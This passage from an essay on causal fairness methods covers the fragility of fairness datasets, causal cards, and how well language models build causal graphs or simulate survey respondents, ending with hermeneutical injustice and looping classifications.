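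The existence of such a cause is itself a causal assumption, and the training goal does not ensure that the network finds it. If a person's name or address reveals their group, as addresses often do in a segregated city, the network can copy this information into the summary. Giving the second predictor the group would then add no information, so the summary would meet the goal as stated while still containing the group.

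### What the records measure

All of these methods start from recorded categories and outcomes, which may be wrong. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, checked the datasets commonly used to test fairness methods for three defects. The first is that the recorded outcome stands in for something else, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure how good its employees are. The second is that the data leave out part of the population. The third is that the institution's own policies affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers a higher interest rate and so makes them more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these defects, and about 60 per cent had all three.

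The last is close to a small-scale structural injustice, because the bank helps produce the records that later seem to justify its decisions.

Small errors in the records can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that a tool flags 20 of the 100 defendants in each of two groups. According to the records, ten people in each group reoffended, and the tool flagged five of them, or half. Now suppose that five more people in each group reoffended without being arrested, and that the tool flagged all five in one group and none in the other. It then flagged 10 of the 15 reoffenders in the first group and 5 of the 15 in the second, or 67 per cent against 33.

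Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of calculation and ran it on 14 datasets. In the census income data, they found that if up to 5 per cent of outcomes were wrong and up to 5 per cent of people were missing, a predictor trained to satisfy equalised odds could violate it by as much as is mathematically possible. Tests that compare how often predictions come true were the most fragile. Demographic parity was the most robust, because it does not use the outcome. In the example, the tool still flags 20 people in each group, however many of them reoffended.

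These are worst cases, and an analyst can narrow them by assuming, for example, that courts miss many crimes but never convict an innocent person. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, then add others one at a time to see which ones affect the result. They also say that interference is hard to include, which is a serious gap for housing or school places, because giving a place to one person denies it to another.

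Mistakes in categories are harder to handle. Statisticians can calculate what happens if some people's race is wrongly recorded, but they have to assume that a correct answer exists. Rho and colleagues divided defendants into African Americans and everyone else, which puts white, Hispanic and Asian defendants in one group. Someone who divided them differently would be asking a different question, not correcting an error. Kasirzadeh and Smart want analysts to state what they take race to be, and to check whether a counterfactual claim stays true when they evaluate it differently. This check can show that a conclusion depends on how race is defined, but it can't show which definition to use.

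### Do simpler tests avoid the problem?

Defenders of causal methods reply that statistical tests of fairness also rest on assumptions but leave them unstated. Loftus and colleagues see making such assumptions explicit as an advantage of causal models. Kusner and colleagues argue, for example, that someone who enforces equal average effects and assures us that the average doesn't hide harm to individuals is making "a counterfactual claim in disguise".

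This is a good reply to anyone who uses a statistical test to certify that a system is fair. A court that relies on equal error rates assumes that arrests track crimes equally well in both groups, and Fawkes and colleagues' worst-case calculations show how much the result depends on this assumption. The reply is weaker against someone who uses a statistic to describe a gap. An auditor can count how many people from each group got a flat without a theory of why, and a change of theory would not make the count wrong.

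Stating an assumption also provides no evidence for it. It gives critics something to challenge, if they see and understand it. But "race has no causal effect on this score" sounds like a discovery, and the causal graph behind it has probably been left out by the time the claim reaches a judge or a newspaper. A statistical claim such as "both groups get high scores at the same rate" is less impressive but harder to misread.

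### How much authority a fairness claim should have

Zanna and colleagues address this difficulty directly. They worry that causal claims gain more institutional force than the evidence behind them warrants, and they set four requirements:

- **Disclosure:** analysts state the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
- **Contestability:** other people can challenge the claim by putting forward a defensible alternative model.
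- **Indeterminacy:** "unresolved" counts as a proper result, with an explanation of what remains open and what evidence might settle it.
- **Proportionality:** the more a conclusion varies between reasonable models, the less authority it has.

The proposed Causal Card is a short document that would keep this information attached to a claim as it passes from analysts to managers and regulators. A card for the COMPAS result might state that Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a high score, that the score is counterfactually fair if race affects none of its causes, and that it could be counterfactually unfair under a model in which race affects where people live. A reader of that card would be much less likely to conclude that the score is fair.

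The requirements do not determine which model is right, and Zanna and colleagues have no general rule for deciding which alternatives are reasonable enough to consider. They haven't tested whether anyone would use the cards properly. They also recognise that institutions can use uncertainty to their advantage. For example, a lender may play it down when seeking approval for its software and emphasise it when someone demands a remedy.

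They accept that proportionality may allow precautions against a risk of serious discrimination while the cause is still in dispute. But somebody then has to bear any loss from acting on a model that may be wrong. Yang and colleagues' rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever assumes that the world is less unfair, would usually assign that loss to the lender rather than to the people it turns away.

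## What AI systems add when they are used to model society

Census data do not record inherited wealth or employers' prejudice, so a causal graph drawn from them alone cannot include either. AI systems can help fill such gaps. Language models' training data include a great deal of writing about wealth and prejudice, so the models can suggest causes missing from a dataset. They can also answer surveys in place of people, and other machine-learning methods can search large datasets for factors that nobody measured directly.

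### Causal graphs from a language model

An analyst gives a language model a list of variables, with a short description of each, and asks which cause which. The answer is a causal graph, which researchers usually check by counting how many of its arrows match those in a graph that experts drew. According to *CaST* (2026), Kıcıman and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer causal relationships from verbal descriptions.

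Some of language models' early success at reconstructing causal graphs came from memorization. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested a model on Asia, a well-known graph that links smoking and a visit to Asia to lung disease. Given the graph's name and its eight variables, the model reproduced the arrows perfectly. In the same test, it got no arrows right for a graph of Alzheimer's disease that experts had published too recently for the model to have seen.

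The paper measures accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the proposed arrows are correct and most of the true arrows are present. One popular way of questioning the model scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Using the PC procedure to combine the model's suggestions with data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Memory isn't the whole explanation, though, because *DMCD* (2026) reports no sign of it in another method that combines a model's suggestions with statistics.

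Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*. They took 292 research papers, removed the causal loop diagram (a graph that allows feedback) from each, and asked ten models to rebuild the diagrams from the text. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.535. It scored 0.85 for drawing arrows that the paper supported, but only 0.31 for finding the arrows in the published diagram. Models did worse where a paper left a relationship implicit.

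Newer models will probably score higher. But a graph with few false arrows and many missing ones is a problem for studying structural injustice, because much of what Young describes consists of background conditions that people take for granted and may never state. Such a graph would make a society look simpler and perhaps fairer than it is.

A causal graph can also score well overall and still contain the one error that matters. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini propose three complete graphs of the Alzheimer's variables, merge the best two and revise the result. Over five runs, this method averaged an F1 score of 0.69, higher than two methods that build a graph piece by piece. Nagesh and colleagues then used each graph to work out whether sex affects cognitive test scores. In the experts'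 graph it does, through brain volume.

The graphs gave the wrong verdict in 12 of the 15 runs, including all five runs of the most accurate method, which usually included no arrow from sex. Omitting one of 19 arrows barely lowers the overall score, but it can make the graph show no effect of sex when there is one. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the error rate is weak evidence about current systems. The researchers could check the verdict against the experts' graph, but, as *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) points out, real datasets lack verified graphs.

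*EconCausal* (2025) tests whether AI models can predict the direction of effects that economists have reported in leading journals. It cautions that predicting an effect correctly does not amount to understanding it. The test also doesn't label the institutions or enforcement conditions that determine whether an effect would hold in another place, and these are the details a model of social structure needs most.

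*BiasCause* (2025) classifies a model's causal graph as biased if a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, causes an outcome that it should not affect, and as "contextually grounded" if the graph only records facts. An arrow from race to income could express a prejudice about ability or summarise discrimination by employers. A developer who trains a model to avoid the prejudice may also teach it to leave out the discrimination.

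The safest way to use language models is to have them suggest what a causal model might include. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the suggestions on which a language model's answers agree, then weighs them against patterns in the data. A suggestion such as "add school budgets" is useful even if the language model is wrong about the size of their effect, because an analyst can look for data on the budgets.

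### Simulated respondents

A researcher can also describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of this method. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 then simulated each person, and the researchers compared its answers with that person's own. Two weeks later, they asked the participants the same questions again to measure how consistent their answers were.

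| Measure | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Spread of answers (people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average link between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Variation that lies along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Size of experimental effects (people = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

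Simulations built from people's demographic attributes agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time, barely more than the 59.3 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common answer. They agreed more often, 75 per cent of the time, with a simulation of no particular person. Young would have expected this, because she denied that a list of shared attributes tells us who the members of a group are. Interviews and surveys helped a great deal, but the simulated population was still too uniform and too neatly divided by ideology.

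An earlier study, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), explains why this uniformity could do harm. It compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers on several topics were also closer to what outsiders imagined than to what members of the group said. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

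Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Online text rarely identifies its author's group, so text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders, and training rewards likely answers over unusual ones. They predicted that newer models trained in the same way would have the same faults. Park and colleagues' results partly support this. When they used demographic descriptions, the older GPT-4o hardly compressed the spread of answers, whereas Opus 5.5 compressed it by 30 per cent. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also cites research in which the later stages of training made models behave less like people. Information from the people being simulated improved the simulations, but someone has to collect it.

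Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, asked whether simulated people fall into the same groups as real ones. For each of two tasks, they described 500 members of a Dutch survey panel to three models and compared the models' predictions with the members' later answers. The descriptions gave background facts and, in most versions, the members' answers from before 2023. On the panel's regular questions, the best version matched 54 per cent of answers, compared with 48 per cent with no information about the person, and it reproduced the overall distribution of answers much better.

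Jia and colleagues then sorted the real and the simulated respondents into clusters according to their answers. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more overlap than chance, eleven of the twelve versions scored between 0 and 0.011, and the other scored 0.133. The simulations were also worst for people with rare patterns of answers. Someone looking for a social position that has no name yet, such as being a suburban worker who depends on city buses, would search for a cluster of such people.

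A model of society needs more than simulated respondents, even perfect ones. If 210 simulated renters answered every question as the real ones would, their answers might show how many would move for a better job, but not how many flats there are. To find out what would happen if the city abolished deposits, a designer has to add landlords, rents and a limited number of flats, and choose rules for how they interact.

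The simulated renters' behaviour would also be doubtful, because interviews did not help Park and colleagues predict people's choices in games played for money. The simulations ranked the effects in the five experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were about five times as large as the real ones. A planner might therefore use the simulations to choose which leaflet about housing benefits to test first, but not to forecast how many people would apply.

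### Hidden factors in large surveys

Causal representation learning tries to infer hidden factors, and the causal relations between them, from their effects on recorded data. Such factors include the unrecorded conditions that Tang and colleagues think underlie an arrow from race to education in a causal graph.

Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, applied a causal model to 85,851 responses to the World Values Survey, using 37 questions. The model assumes that each person has a few hidden characteristics, which affect one another and determine the person's answers. The researchers used it to find three characteristics, without giving it the questions' topics. One matched questions about economic hardship, and another matched demographics (age and marital status). The third, which they labelled cultural conservatism, matched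 questions about work, men's role in it, and religion. In the resulting graph, hardship and demographics both influence conservatism.

The direction of these arrows depends on an assumption about how countries differ. Suppose that 20 per cent of people in country A and 60 per cent in country B live in hardship. In both countries, 70 per cent of people in hardship and 30 per cent of everyone else hold conservative views. If hardship causes conservatism, the countries differ in only one mechanism, the one that determines how many people live in hardship. If conservatism causes hardship, they differ in two mechanisms, because conservatism is more common in B (54 per cent, against 38 in A) and conservatives there are more often in hardship (78 per cent, against 37 in A). Both explanations fit the figures exactly. Garg and colleagues' model favours explanations in which few mechanisms change,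 so it would favour the first.

Without this preference, they say, the factors would be the same but the causal graph would be "completely arbitrary". The preference is reasonable if countries differ through isolated changes, but much less reasonable if institutions reinforce one another, as they do in Young's theory. For example, if a religious party shaped both the schools and the welfare system in country B, it could have changed both mechanisms, and the rule might then choose the wrong direction.

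A model can fit the data better yet be worse at identifying which mechanisms changed. Garg and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew which mechanisms had changed. When they dropped a rule that excludes negligible changes, the model predicted the data better, but its error rate in identifying the changed mechanisms rose from 26 to 55 per cent, about as bad as guessing. Nobody knows which mechanisms changed in the World Values Survey data, and the researchers say that randomised studies remain the best way to verify causal claims. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) states the general result that observational data cannot separate hidden causes without assumptions about structure or some kind of intervention.

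Most of the factors also describe respondents rather than institutions. In the fitted model, Americans are less conservative than the baseline at every level of hardship. American laws, schools and churches presumably help explain this shift, but the model estimates only its size and direction. A researcher who wanted to know what to reform would have to investigate the causes separately.

### What greater capability could change

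Better AI should reduce several of these shortcomings. A capable system could read forty years of council minutes, school budgets and court records, find the date of every change to a bus route or zoning rule, and turn constants in a small model into variables. These records would also let it measure some common causes that were previously hidden. It could apply one definition of eviction to thousands of case files. It could also fit thousands of rival causal models, whereas Russell and colleagues' experiments each used a short list written by hand.

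Searching harder does not help choose between two models that agree about everything observable, like those of the lottery city and the divided city. A related but less absolute difficulty is that no society without the injustice exists. Some cities have plenty of public housing and others limit deposits, and an AI system might combine their experience into a better forecast than any historian could make. But all of these cities have injustices too, and running a simulation a million times doesn't add evidence about a city that has never existed. A government could test part of the forecast by building the housing, which requires money and authority.

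Deciding which influences are unjust is a moral judgment. A language model may well set out the arguments about department choice at Berkeley better than most admissions committees would, but its conclusion would still need reasons that the applicants can examine and dispute. Polling simulated citizens would be a poor shortcut, because even Park and colleagues' richest simulations, when not trained on other participants' answers, tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology.

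### Experiences without a name

The text itself may also be incomplete, which is a more basic problem. *Equity Bias* (2026) draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguished two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes listeners give a speaker too little credibility. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts that some people need to understand and describe what happens to them. In Fricker's example, women in the 1960s faced sexual harassment at work but had no term for it, so others dismissed or misunderstood them.

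If an analyst in 1965 could have asked a language model trained on the newspapers and personnel files of the time why women left their jobs, it might have listed marriage, low pay and temperament. It might have omitted managers' behaviour or called it "office romance", and a causal graph based on that answer would have had no variable for the injustice. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes a present-day version of this problem, in which the training data for a language lack the words for a community's own concepts.

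People can describe an experience before anyone has a general term for it. A woman in 1965 could write to a friend about what her supervisor had done. A system that processed thousands of such letters might group them, and personnel records might show that resignations were concentrated under certain managers. Garg and colleagues' model found its factors without knowing the survey's topics, so a method like this could in principle pick out an injustice before it had a name.

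That reply is sound where somebody recorded the experience, but researchers may still fail to recognise the pattern. Garg and colleagues interpreted their factors by comparing them with the survey's topics and with an established map of cultural values. A factor that matched neither might have looked like noise. Open-ended interviews help more, because participants can raise subjects that no questionnaire includes. However, Park and colleagues' interviews were all in English, and Wang and colleagues note that 37 per cent of the world's people have never used the internet. Fricker's argument therefore identifies a defect in training text, but more conversations with people whose experiences are missing from it could repair some of that defect.

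### Classifications that change people

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases where classifying people changes them, so that the classification may then have to change too. Young's example of assimilated Jews in Vichy France has the same form. AI systems that sort people into new categories could start such loops much faster than a census does.

Suppose an AI system identifies a category of "unstable tenants", 30 per cent of whom miss a rent payment each year. Landlords respond by asking these tenants for a deposit of three months' rent instead of one. This leaves the tenants with less savings, and the next year 40 per cent miss a payment. The category now looks more accurate, partly because landlords acted on it.

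A modeller can answer that this is ordinary feedback. With dated variables, this year's classification affects next year's savings, which affect next year's payments, much as late payments did in Zhang and Hosoi's mortgage model. This is a good answer as long as the variables' meanings don't change.

But suppose the tenants learn about the category, form a union and withhold rent in protest. Missed payments rise to 60 per cent, and many are now protests by tenants who have savings. An equation that links missed payments to low savings would fail, and refitting it to newer data would not reveal why. An AI system that also processed the union's leaflets might detect the change sooner than a landlord would, and the modeller could then add a variable for the protest. Nobody could have included that variable at the start, because the union did not exist until the classification gave its members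 something in common.

Loops can also help the people in a category. Once women had the term "sexual harassment", they could recognise one another's experiences and make formal complaints. If an employer received five complaints one year and fifty the next, a model that treated complaints as a fixed measure of managers' behaviour would show the behaviour becoming ten times worse, though it might have stayed the same or improved.
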